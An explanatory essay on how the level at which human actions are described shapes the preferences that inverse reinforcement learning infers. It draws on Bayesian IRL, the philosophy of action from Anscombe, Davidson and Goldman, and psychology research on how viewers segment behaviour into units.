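# Choosing the Level of Description for Human Actions in Preference Inference

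## What must be decided before preferences can be inferred from behaviour?

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists use it to estimate how people who own certain cars under one tax regime would fare under another. Machine-learning researchers use it when they want a program to pursue a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. Both start from a record of behaviour, and someone has to decide what to include in it. The same behaviour usually fits several true descriptions, and the preference an observer infers depends on which one they write down.

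Maya, for instance, taps her phone and sends $200 to her brother, as she had promised him. An observer can record these few seconds in four kinds of terms, or levels of description.

| Level | What the observer records | Alternatives the observer has in mind | Preference the observer would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | A thumb presses glass | Pressing elsewhere, using another finger, not pressing | Maya favours small, easy thumb movements |
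| Task | She makes a transfer in a banking app | Paying in cash, using another app, doing it later | She likes quick electronic payment |
| Social | She keeps a promise | Breaking it, asking her brother for more time | She cares about her word, or about him |
| Financial | Her savings fall by $200 | Leaving the money where it is, investing it | She puts little weight on saving |

All four records are accurate, though philosophers dispute whether they describe one action or four. A helpful program would do quite different things for Maya depending on which record it used. With the motor record, it would move the confirm button closer to her thumb. With the social record, it might remind her of her other promises. With the financial record, it might stop warning her when her savings run low, which could be the opposite of what she wants. If Maya hates to see her savings shrink and pays anyway,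 her reluctance makes the payment stronger evidence that the promise matters to her, but the program could not infer this from the financial record alone.

### How inverse reinforcement learning uses the record

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions, that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell and show that its equations are very similar to those of dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that originated separately. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The recommended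 routes were 16 to 24% better on a global measure of quality.

An IRL problem consists of states, actions, transitions and a reward. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, use the example of a car. The states are its possible locations and orientations, and the actions are the control signals that reach the steering and brakes. The transition function gives the probability of each next state once the driver has acted in the present one. The observer has all of these and lacks the reward function, R. A Bayesian observer looks for it with this formula:

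P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the observer finds a reward function R before seeing the behaviour. P(behaviour | R), the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if R were what the person wanted. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate R, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for data that consist of pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, each a state and the action that the person took in it. They assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, a rule for acting that depends only on the current state. These assumptions let them multiply together the probabilities of the separate actions. For each action they use a model that later papers call Boltzmann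 rationality, or noisy rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. The rationality parameter β sets how much more often people pick better actions than worse ones. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) still describes a likelihood of this softmax form as the standard approach.

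Suppose the observer records Maya's action as keeping a promise, with breaking it as the only alternative, and initially considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, keeping the promise is worth 2 units more to her than breaking it, and under the second it is worth 1 unit less. If β is 1, the probability that she keeps the promise is 0.88 under the first function and 0.27 under the second, so the observer's belief in the first rises from 50% to 77%. If β is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.550 and 0.475, and the belief rises only to 54%.

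The observer had already described Maya's action as "keeping a promise" before calculating anything. An observer who instead recorded a thumb press, with presses elsewhere on the screen as the alternatives, could do the same calculation and end up with a confident belief about which thumb movements Maya prefers. In the formula, a belongs to a fixed list of actions, the sum runs over that list, and no term represents the probability that the list was a good one. The observer can't choose between the two descriptions just by checking which record the model predicts better, because predicting one of two social outcomes is a different task from predicting one of several thousand touch points, and the raw probabilities aren't comparable.

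Skalse and Abate (2024) note in a footnote to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer may or may not know the transition function, the starting state or how heavily the person discounts the future. But the observer generally has to know the states and actions, because a policy is by definition a mapping from states to actions. Their main results show that several reward functions usually fit the same policy even when the actions are settled, and that under the standard models of behaviour a mild mistake about the discount rate or the transition function can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

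In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the list of actions. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, allow actions as low-level as setting the voltages in a robot arm's motors and as high-level as deciding whether to go to graduate school. In an exercise, they point out that driving could be described as muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque of the tyres, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is a reason to prefer one of these descriptions or whether the choice is free. They write that choosing representations is "at present more art than science".

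The freedom to choose the list of actions does limited harm when the actions belong to a robot. The designer gives the robot its actions, so if the list is poor, the robot drives poorly and the designer notices. Maya, however, was already acting before anyone listed her actions. A poor list leads to a wrong reward function for her, and nobody can compare it with the right one because nobody observes her reward.

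### Segmentation, description and choice set

To record a person's actions, an observer must make three decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is segmentation, or where each action begins and ends in the stream of behaviour. The second is description, or which terms to record each action in. The third is the choice set, or which alternatives the observer assumes the person was choosing from.

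Even at the task level, an observer has to decide whether Maya did one thing (sent money) or five (unlocked the phone, opened the app, picked her brother's name, typed the amount, confirmed). The likelihood has one factor for each action, so counting five actions means specifying a set of alternatives for each of them. If the observer instead counts one action, from her first touch to her last, it can still be described as making a transfer or as keeping a promise. The observer also has to decide which alternatives belong in the choice set. Comparing a $200 transfer with no transfer gives information about Maya's willingness to help, while comparing it with transfers of $100 and $500 gives information about the size of her generosity.

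In practice, the decisions affect each other. Someone who describes the episode as keeping a promise will be inclined to say it began earlier, when Maya gave her word. An observer will also think of "breaking the promise" as an alternative only if the description includes a promise.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) formally treats every kind of human feedback to a robot as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen spelled out. When someone switches a robot off, the set contains switching it off and doing nothing. A "grounding function" maps each option to a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions that the reward function can score. Switching off maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing maps to the path it was about to take. The person's choice is then evidence that stopping there has a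 higher reward than continuing. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot does not observe an implicit set and may get it wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021).

The grounding function maps a choice that already has a name to the trajectories that the choice stands for, so it does not determine how to describe the behaviour. Somebody, or another program, must already have recognised a hand on the button as "switching off" and ruled out that the person stumbled against it.

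### When the data are video or text

Steinhardt and Evans worry about that prior act of recognition. They think IRL is appealing partly because any record of human behaviour could serve as data, including Facebook's logs, YouTube videos, history books and literature. But the usual methods require the observer to know the environment's transitions and to have observations in the form of state-action pairs. A driver parking a car meets both conditions, since a computer can log the controls and a simulator can supply the transitions. A YouTube video meets neither, because its frames show only part of the scene, often jump forward in time, and don't separate the state from the action. In a video of two co-pilots, an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod.

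The observer therefore needs a further model that links the frames to the states and actions behind them. If v is the video, and s and a are now whole sequences of states and actions, the likelihood becomes a sum over every pair of sequences that could have produced it:

P(v | R) = Σ P(v | s, a) × P(s, a | R)

The sum accounts for uncertainty about which action took place, but not for uncertainty about the list of actions itself, because every sequence in the sum uses the same list.

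Steinhardt and Evans hold that any model of human actions brings in substantive assumptions about how people's values relate to their behaviour. Their example is a pilot who reflexively hits back at an attacker. They suggest that philosophers and neuroscientists might investigate the mental processes that preceded the blow to decide whether it is evidence about his values. A programmer who runs a ready-made action classifier over the video has in effect already decided. If the classifier outputs "hits attacker", the blow enters the data as a choice, and reward functions that score hitting above ducking become more probable. If it discards involuntary movements, the blow is left out of the data. In either case, the IRL algorithm has only the labels to work from. Steinhardt and Evans argue that it cannot learn a better way of labelling because it never observes the mental processes that connect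 rewards to actions.

More footage would help up to a point. A pilot who also lashes out when doing so endangers the plane is behaving as if the blow had little to do with what he wants, and an algorithm could register this as a low β. But a pilot who misjudged the danger would also produce a low β, and telling the two apart requires a theory of which movements people control, which is what the programmer wanted from the classifier. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker called Bob who would keep smoking in many imagined circumstances, even if there were a universally effective treatment. They argue that this does not prove he values smoking. Their argument seems sound for purely behavioural data. Reaction times or muscle recordings might separate a reflex from a decision, but someone would still have to decide whether reflexes count.

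Computer logs can record both what was on the screen and each click, which seems to make inference easier, but by default they describe actions at the level of the interface. Maya's bank may have a flawless log of her taps, but that log won't include her promise. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an algorithm that infers a person's goals from key-presses on a laptop. If the person keeps forgetting passwords, the algorithm might conclude that they intend to keep resetting them, even though the log records every key-press correctly.

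The essay is roughly a decade old, and software has since become far better at naming what people do. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes a system that takes video of a scene and produces a description of the person's intention. It was trained on videos labelled with the "true" intention, so it inherits from those labels both a level of description and a view of what counts as intended. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real videos. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 57% right, against a human average of 91%. Those models are more than a year old, and the gap has probably narrowed. Closing it would not resolve the pilot's case, because the benchmark measures agreement with answers chosen by human annotators, and a model with a perfect score would only reproduce their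 opinion about reflexes.

Other researchers try to do without action labels because, as *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains, most methods need trajectories with labelled actions, and the vast majority of video on the internet has none. A latent action model compresses the difference between two consecutive frames into a short code, then uses the code and the earlier frame to predict the later one. Ideally, the code corresponds to the action. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear version and finds that, under certain assumptions, it amounts to principal component analysis, a statistical technique that keeps the changes that vary most. The code can recover the action without labels if the person causes all the change in the scene, but it may capture the movement of other people in the background instead.

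In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) proved for the linear case that when the background varies enough, the usual training objective always lets information about the next frame's background leak into the code. They also tested a trained model on robot video. When they computed the code from a later frame in which a different robot made the same movement, the model's prediction looked like that other robot. A few action labels reduce the problem, as do descriptions in language, but in both cases a person is again telling the system what to treat as the action. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would recover only one of Maya's four records, the movement of her thumb, because that is the closest equivalent to the control signal that this research treats as the "true action".

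*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns a reward from video without action data. It estimates how far apart in time two frames are and uses this as a measure of progress through the task. The method has difficulty with tasks that involve a lot of back-and-forth motion. It also depends on clips that show one task advancing towards its end, so whoever cut the clips has already done the segmentation.

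## When someone does one thing, how many actions are there?

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether records like the four describing Maya's transfer describe one action or several. Much of the argument concerns an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man is pumping drinking water into the cistern of a house. The party chiefs who live there with their families control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. Someone has poisoned the water at its source, hoping that better people will govern once the chiefs are dead, and has told the man at the pump about the plan.

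The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints a scene in which a man's arm goes up and down, its muscles contract, nerve fibres produce certain substances, the arm's shadow makes a face seem to look out of a rockery, and a pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe then asks what the man is doing.

### How the question "Why?" orders the descriptions

Anscombe sorts the true answers with the question "Why?", meant as a request for the man's reason and not for a cause or for evidence. Why is he moving his arm? To work the pump. Why is he working the pump? To fill the cistern. Why is he filling the cistern? To poison the household. She calls the resulting series the A–D order:

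- A: he moves his arm up and down.
- B: he works the pump.
- C: he fills the cistern.
- D: he poisons the household.

Each description gives an intention with which the man does what the previous one describes, and D gives an intention with which he does all the others. Thompson (1998) points out in *Intention* that the man plans in the opposite order, beginning with the end and reasoning back to the movement of his arm.

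The man can go on answering after D by saying that he wants better people in power. But he hopes this will happen later, and he is not yet doing it. According to Anscombe, if he admits that pumping won't bring better people to power, he cannot be pumping in order to bring them to power. The questions end when he says what is desirable about the thing he wants. After that it makes no sense to ask what he wants it for, though one can still criticise him for wanting it.

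The question doesn't apply if the man can truthfully reply that he didn't know he was doing the thing. He may not know about the rhythm, and he probably couldn't name the muscles. What he doesn't know about needn't be a separate part of what he does. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank, and sawing Smith's plank is not a further thing he does. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the spasm people sometimes have as they fall asleep. It does apply if the answer is "for no particular reason".

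An action is *intentional under a description* if the question applies to it when someone describes it that way. The man's action is intentional under "filling the cistern" but not under "clicking out a rhythm".

As a definition, this has counterexamples. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, objects that people who deceive themselves can act intentionally without knowing why. He adds that someone who falls from dizziness may know, without looking, that she is falling and why, yet she doesn't fall intentionally. An observer can still use the question to sort ordinary cases, but the person's answers may not settle every one.

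### One event or many acts?

Anscombe held that the man performs one action, which has at least four descriptions. Davidson takes the same view in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but that was not his reason for alerting the prowler, even though the flipping and the alerting are the same event. A reason therefore explains an action only under certain descriptions. Davidson accordingly requires a "primary reason" for an action A under a description d to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under d, has that property.

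The condition also helps to separate actions from things that happen to people. Davidson counts an event as someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. If a man empties a cup of coffee on purpose, thinking it is tea, then spilling the coffee is his action, though he did not spill coffee intentionally. If someone else jogs his hand and the coffee spills, the spill is not his action. By this test, the pilot's reflexive blow is not an action either, unless he meant to do something by it.

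In his 1970 book *A Theory of Human Action*, Alvin Goldman argued that the man at the pump performs many acts. For Goldman, an act is a particular person's having a particular property, such as pumping, at a particular time. Pumping and poisoning are different properties, so the man's pumping and his poisoning are different acts. Given the circumstances, doing the first is enough for the man to have done the second. Goldman called this relation level generation and distinguished four kinds of it.

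| Kind of generation | How the first act generates the second | Example | What an observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first act has an effect, and the second act is bringing about that effect | By pumping, the man fills the cistern | What caused what |
| Conventional | A rule makes the first act count as the second | By extending an arm from a car window, a driver signals a turn | The rule |
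| Simple | Some other fact, neither an effect nor a rule, makes the second description true | By jumping six feet when George has jumped five, Ann outjumps George | The surrounding facts |
| Augmentation | The second act is the first one with a manner or circumstance added | In pumping, the man pumps quickly | How, when or where the person did it |

Someone watching only the man's arm could recognise that he is pumping quickly, but would miss most of the actions that the other three kinds generate.

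The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out the arguments on each side. Anscombe complained that counting several acts here is like counting the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men, when both are Dickens. On Goldman's view, a man who pumps at noon while smiling performs at least three pumpings: a pumping, a pumping at noon and a pumping while smiling. The view also blocks the seemingly obvious inference that if the man's pumping took place at noon, his pumping and his pumping at noon are the same thing.

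The one-event view also has difficulties with time and causation. The man moves his hands before he poisons the household, and he causes the poisoning by moving his hands. If the movement and the poisoning are the same event, it seems to follow that he moved his hands before he moved his hands, and that the movement caused itself. Some defenders reply that whether a statement about order or causation is true can depend on how it describes the events. Others say that the conclusion is true and only sounds wrong, as it sounds wrong to say that a man married his widow. A more recent response treats an action as a process with stages, so that the hand movement is an early stage of the poisoning, much as an acorn is an early stage of an oak.

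In 1965, Joel Feinberg named a related feature of action the accordion effect. An observer can stretch the description of what someone did to include its effects, or squeeze it down to the movement that caused them. Davidson moved his finger, which moved the switch, so he flipped the switch. The light came on, so he also turned on the light. If the alarmed prowler had knocked over a vase and woken the neighbours, an observer could also say that Davidson woke the neighbours. This stretching has no obvious stopping point, so a program that listed a person's actions by tracing effects would collect true descriptions that had less and less to do with what the person wanted.

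### Is there a smallest action?

The accordion seems to have a limit in the other direction. The man poisons the household by pumping, and pumps by moving his arm. If he moves his arm without doing anything else in order to move it, moving it is a *basic action*. The main argument that basic actions must exist is a regress argument. If doing anything required doing something else first, nobody could ever begin. Similarly, a person who knew how to do each thing only by doing another would never know how to do any of them.

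Davidson proposed that all basic actions are bodily movements, if "movement" is read broadly enough to include standing still and perhaps making a decision. On his view, everything else people do consists of these same movements, described in terms of their effects, and the effects themselves are "up to nature".

Davidson considered the objection that people cannot always separate their movements from the results. Someone who ties a shoelace usually can't say how their fingers move, and may be unable to make the same movements without a lace. He answered that we can always describe the person as moving their body in just the way required to tie the lace. This preserves the claim that the action is a bodily movement, but it describes the movement by its task, which is the only way the person knows it. A motion-capture system could describe the same movement by joint angles, but the person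 neither knew nor chose it under that description.

"Basic" also has several senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a baseball pitch. The pitch may be basic in terms of know-how, since the pitcher may be unable to make those hand movements except by throwing a ball. It is not basic in terms of means and ends, because the pitcher moves the hand in order to pitch. Whether it is causally basic depends on whether the hand movement counts as a separate action that causes it. A designer who asks for a person's basic actions could therefore get different lists depending on the sense used, and the list based on know-how would change as the person learned.

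For many years most philosophers agreed that there must be basic actions in all three senses. In 2008 Michael Thompson challenged this for means and ends. Suppose someone intentionally pushes a stone from α to ω. On the way, they push it to the halfway point, β, and they seem to do this intentionally too. The same holds for the point halfway to β, and so on without end. The person covers each stretch by covering a shorter one, so there is no smallest stretch. Most actions take time, so one can divide almost any of them this way.

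Douglas Lavin gave another argument in 2013. If a basic action takes a few seconds, things must happen during those seconds, but by definition the person does none of them as a means to the action. The person would then stand in the same relation to the parts of their own action as to any other event. Lavin accepts that this could happen occasionally, but thinks it would be alarming if it were true of everything people do. He concludes that people would then be cut off from their own actions and unable to know in the usual way what they were doing.

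Thompson's argument depends on whether someone who intentionally does the whole also intentionally does every part. This is plausible for half the distance, but much less so for the millionth micrometre, which the person could neither see nor stop at. Thompson's supporters can say that Anscombe's question still has an answer, since the person is crossing that micrometre because they are pushing the stone to ω. Opponents can reply that the person had no idea they were crossing it. Will Small and Kim Frost, among others, have looked for an explanation in practical skill, which lets people carry out steps without consciously representing them, but the dispute remains open.

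A system built on motor acts can proceed before philosophers settle how many actions there are, because it has to divide the movement somewhere anyway. But where it divides the movement can change the preference it infers. Suppose an observer initially considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, having the stone at ω is worth 1 unit more to the person than leaving it anywhere short of ω, and under the second it is worth 1 unit less. Pushing takes no effort, and β is 1. If the observer records the push as one action, with leaving the stone as the alternative, the probability of the push is 0.73 under the first function and 0.27 under the second, so belief in the first rises from 50% to 73%.

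Now suppose that the stone takes the same path, but the observer records ten shorter pushes and assumes that the person could have stopped for good before each one. Under the first function, carrying on is better by 1 unit every time, so each push has a probability of 0.73 and the likelihood of all ten is 0.73¹⁰. Under the second, the person loses nothing by making any of the first nine pushes, since they can still stop short of ω, so each of those has a probability of 0.5 and the last has a probability of 0.27. The ten pushes are now about 83 times as probable under the first function as under the second, and the observer's belief in the first rises to 99%.

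The designer could lower β to compensate, but the right amount depends on how often the person actually considered stopping. Thompson's argument is compatible with this number being finite, even small. An action may have no smallest part even if the person made only one decision about it. This is a problem for the motor foundation because a record of the movement does not contain the number of decisions, however finely a camera or sensor divides it.

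### What the count changes for preference inference

The dispute between Davidson and Goldman matters much less to the result. Davidson would say that the man's action was intentional under the description "filling the cistern" but not under "clicking out a rhythm". Goldman would say that the filling was an intentional act and the clicking was not. Either way, the observer has to find out which descriptions or acts reflect what the man wanted.

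The count could do harm if a programmer treated Goldman's acts as independent evidence. Once the man moves his arm, and given that the pump works and the water contains poison, the other acts follow. Their probabilities are therefore 1:

P(arm, pump, fill, poison | R) = P(arm | R) × 1 × 1 × 1

This equals the likelihood for Davidson's single event, provided P(arm | R) takes account of everything the man expects the movement to do. A program that gave each act its own softmax factor would count one decision four times. If each factor favoured some reward function by 2.7 to 1, the product would favour it by about 55 to 1.

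Even if we agree that only one event took place, we still have to decide which of its features the person wanted. Davidson notes that he turned on the light at a precise moment and in a particular way, but his wanting the light on left those details open, and any of an indefinitely large number of actions would have satisfied it. Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, gives the example of someone who means to put a book on a table. They put it in a particular spot, but they did not mean to put it in any particular spot. A program that scored every feature of the event would begin to infer that the person likes that spot. More observations would correct this if the spot varied from day to day, but they might not if the person always used the same corner out of habit.

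People also make mistakes about what they are doing. In one of Davidson's examples, an officer torpedoes a ship he thinks is the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is his action, because it is the same event as his attempt to sink the *Tirpitz*, but a program that used this description would infer the wrong target. Thompson recalls Anscombe's comparison between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper would correct the basket to match his own list. Preference inference tries to recover the shopper's list from data that resemble the detective's.

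A person can have a reason for an action but do it for a different reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to a barber who also sells cream soda. He wants a haircut and would like a soda, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that only the wish for a haircut caused the trip. Other philosophers appeal to what the person would have done if things had been different. An observer might learn that Larry would have gone even if the barber had no soda, but not if he couldn't get a haircut. Preference inference can use the same comparisons, though for a slightly different purpose. Larry's liking for soda is a real preference, and a program designed to serve him should not set it to zero because it didn't explain this trip.

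### Side effects that the person foresees

Anscombe varies her example so that the man knows about the poison but truthfully says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. She holds that this kind of answer does not make poisoning the household intentional. The man knew what he was doing under that description, so he can't plead ignorance, but he was not pumping in order to poison anyone.

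Others disagree about how to use the word "intentionally." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) says that a man who keeps pumping for pay after he learns the water is poisoned does poison the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their deaths. Gilbert Harman and Michael Bratman used foreseen effects like these to argue against what Bratman called the Simple View, that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it. Both sides agree that the deaths were not the man's aim, and preference inference can use that point without settling what "intentional" means.

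An observer can learn from the paid man's choice how much he minds the deaths compared with how much he wants the wage. Suppose the wage is worth 2 units to him, refusing the job is worth 0, and β is 1. The observer considers four values that the deaths might have for him and starts by giving each a probability of 25%. The last column shows what happens if the man can later choose between the poisoned pump and a clean one at the same wage, and picks the clean one.

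| Value of the deaths to him | Probability that he pumps | Belief after he pumps | Belief after he also chooses the clean pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2: he wants them | 0.98 | 36% | 10% |
| 0: he is indifferent | 0.88 | 32% | 36% |
| −1: he minds, but wants the wage more | 0.73 | 27% | 44% |
| −4: he minds more than he wants the wage | 0.12 | 4% | 10% |

The decision to pump is strong evidence against the last possibility but does little to distinguish the other three, because a killer, an indifferent man and a reluctant man would all probably take the job. The second choice distinguishes them better because the wage is the same for both pumps and the deaths are the main difference.

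An observer who recorded only "does his job", with going unpaid as the alternative, would leave the deaths out of the reward function and learn nothing about how much the man minds them. Suppose the observer instead recorded only "poisons the household" and left out the wage. With the same starting beliefs, the observer would raise the probability that the man wants the deaths to 53% after the first choice, because the record would contain no other explanation for that choice.

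A record limited to the descriptions under which a person acts intentionally, in Anscombe's sense, is too narrow for preference inference because it would omit the drawbacks that the person knowingly accepted. A record of every true description is too broad, since it would include the shadow that the man in her example casts on the rockery as he pumps water. A better record covers what the person knew or expected. Comparing the action with its alternatives can then show whether each expected effect attracted the person, put them off or made no difference.

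That boundary differs from the one people use to assign blame. The University of Notre Dame essay suggests asking whether people knew, or should have known, that a description fit what they were doing. A man who should have known about the poison but didn't may be culpable, yet an observer can learn almost nothing from his pumping about how he values the household's lives. If he suspected something and deliberately avoided asking, the observer has a second choice to record, with asking as the alternative.

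## How do people and programs divide behaviour into actions?

Anscombe and Davidson begin with actions that someone has already picked out of the stream of behaviour, such as pumping water or flipping a switch. Psychologists have studied how people pick out actions, mostly by asking them to watch films and mark where one action ends and the next begins. A program that labels video or computer logs has to divide behaviour in a similar way, and a programmer has usually decided beforehand which kinds of unit the program can find.

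### Where viewers see one action end and the next begin

Darren Newtson introduced the standard method for studying how people divide behaviour into actions in 1973. Viewers watch a film and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and a different one has begun. The experimenter tells them there are no right or wrong answers. In *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, Newtson (1977) gives the example of someone who turns, walks over, pushes a door closed, turns again and walks back. One viewer may see five actions where another sees only one, closing the door.

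Experimenters can also ask viewers for the largest or the smallest units that seem natural. In tests of *IBES*, a tool for writing instructions, viewers divided one film into an average of 4.6 units when asked for large ones and 12.0 when asked for small ones. For a second film, about a pump, the averages were 6.1 and 18.1.

The divisions are fairly stable over time, whether viewers mark small or large units. Newtson showed 57 students eight short films, including a woman setting a table, a man cheating on a test and an interpretive dance, then showed them again five weeks later. He counted the button presses in each two-second interval and correlated the counts from the two sessions. The correlation was 0.61 for small units, 0.62 for large ones and 0.63 when viewers chose the size themselves. Table-setting gave some of the most consistent results, and the dance gave the least consistent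 ones when viewers chose the size. Students who marked many units in one film also tended to mark many in another, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. A dataset that relies on one annotator will therefore partly reflect that annotator's habits.

These figures compare a group with itself. Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011), in *The Shape of Action*, describe people as remarkably consistent with one another too, even though they could divide an activity at any instant. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* measures this agreement for animated maps, which are very different from human action. Agreement between viewers was 0.64 when the researchers presented the maps as showing changes over days and 0.61 when they presented them as showing changes over years, both above the level expected from random presses. Viewers averaged 12.2 presses per animation when the changes were described as daily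 and 9.8 when they were described as yearly, although individual viewers varied a great deal.

The boundaries people mark when an experimenter gives them a button seem to be part of how they watch, rather than something they invent for the task. Newtson tested this by removing between a sixth and a half of a second from various points in nine films and asking 21 new viewers to report any missing action. These viewers had not been asked to divide the films into actions, yet they noticed gaps more readily at the boundaries that earlier viewers had marked than in the middle of a unit.

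*What's Happening?* (Zacks and Tversky, 1997) tested whether small units fit inside large ones. The researchers filmed actors making a bed, washing dishes, assembling a saxophone and fertilising houseplants, following a twelve-step script for each. Thirty-two Stanford students divided all four films twice, once into the largest natural units (coarse) and once into the smallest (fine), and said what had just happened after marking each boundary. On average, a coarse boundary fell 2.5 seconds from the nearest fine one, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance. When the researchers divided the films into one-second bins, coarse and fine boundaries fell in the same bin 2.50 times per student per film, compared with 1.92 expected by chance.

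The second result is statistically clear but fairly small, so fine units tend to fit inside coarse ones, but not reliably. If the fit were perfect, an observer could turn a fine record into a coarse one just by merging neighbouring units. When the boundaries differ by a couple of seconds, merging is a reasonable approximation for washing dishes, but it could put a short action, such as a tap on a screen, into the wrong unit.

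The fit was closer for the two familiar activities than for the saxophone and the houseplants, which suggests that viewers use what they already know about an activity. Kurby and Zacks found that both coarse and fine boundaries were related to changes in the actor's goals and subgoals. In *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, viewers who described each unit as they marked it produced a stronger hierarchy than viewers who only marked boundaries. Dataset annotators nearly always have to name the units they mark, so their labels may be tidier than the units an ordinary viewer perceives.

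The number of units viewers mark can also depend on what they stand to gain. In one of Newtson's experiments, men watched a film of someone trying to build a Tinkertoy structure within three minutes. Those with no money at stake marked an average of 20.5 units, those who would win 25 cents if the builder succeeded marked 22.2, and those who would win $2 marked 12.2. Newtson suspected that the $2 prize excited the men and narrowed their attention.

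The size of the units also affected what viewers concluded about the person. In a 1973 experiment, Newtson asked some viewers of a film for the smallest units and other viewers of the same film for the largest. The first group were more confident in their judgements of the man in the film, made finer distinctions about him, and more often explained his behaviour by his character. In the previous section, dividing one push of the stone into ten similarly raised the observer's confidence. Newtson argues that people who use smaller units take in more information, which may be partly true. But if some of their confidence came from counting one decision several times, as happened with the stone, a program that copies human segmentation would copy that mistake.

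### What people think they are doing

Viewers' boundaries show how an action looks from outside. The person acting also has a description of it in mind, and Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory concerns how that description changes. In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) rank descriptions with the word "by", much as Goldman did. One description is higher than another if the person does the first by doing the second. For example, someone prepares for guests by cleaning the house, and cleans the house by washing the floors.

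According to the theory, people have one description in mind at a time and use it to guide what they do. They prefer a high-level description, which gives the action's purpose or effect. If they can't keep the action going under that description, they drop to a lower-level one that covers the mechanics. An unskilled cook who sets out to make a meal will soon be thinking about where the kettle is. Once the action runs smoothly, people move up again, though not always to the description they started with.

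Wegner and colleagues describe a telephone survey of people at different stages of getting married. Those surveyed a month before the wedding strongly endorsed "expressing my love" as a description of what they were doing. Those surveyed the day before favoured "hiring a photographer" and "getting a special outfit". A month after the wedding, these two descriptions were less popular, and "getting problems", a new high-level description, had become more popular.

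The survey could not show that dealing with the details makes people open to a new description, so the researchers ran an experiment. They recruited 40 students who drank coffee daily and told them the study was about its physiological effects. All of them were given decaffeinated coffee, some in an ordinary cup and saucer and others in a cup fixed to the top of a tin can full of rocks, which stood 20 cm high and weighed half a kilogram.

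Each student then filled in one of two questionnaires, rating how certain they were that coffee had each of 17 effects on them. The first listed only ways that coffee might make them seek stimulation, including one that mentioned loud, exciting music. The second listed ways that it might make them avoid stimulation and prefer soft, restful music. Finally, with electrodes attached, the students listened to music on headphones for eight minutes and adjusted the volume as they liked, while the experimenter secretly recorded the setting five times.

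After drinking from the awkward cup, students with the "seeking" questionnaire set the volume at 5.47 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and students with the "avoiding" questionnaire set it at 4.03 (p < 0.05). After the ordinary cup, the averages were 4.22 and 5.20, a difference in the opposite direction that was not statistically significant. The effect of the questionnaire therefore depended on the cup (F(1, 36) = 8.16, p < 0.01). The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups had only 8 to 13 students each and the unexplained reversal among the ordinary-cup drinkers contributes to the overall result.

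To check that the cup changed how people thought about drinking, the researchers gave the same two kinds of cup to another 32 students and asked them to rate 30 descriptions of what they were doing. Mechanical descriptions, such as "swallowing", received 55% of the total ratings from students with awkward cups and 43% from those with ordinary ones. Descriptions such as "promoting my caffeine habit" received 8% and 12% respectively.

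Describing an action at a lower level can be useful. In *That's Easy For You to Say*, Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza had 52 students each deliver a prepared speech to a camera in favour of tougher penalties for cheating. They told some students that the audience already agreed and others that it would be hard to persuade. Half the students concentrated on being persuasive, while the other half had to watch a red light that signalled when to speak up. Students who expected a friendly audience stumbled less when they concentrated on persuading, but those who expected a sceptical one stumbled less when they had to attend to their voices.

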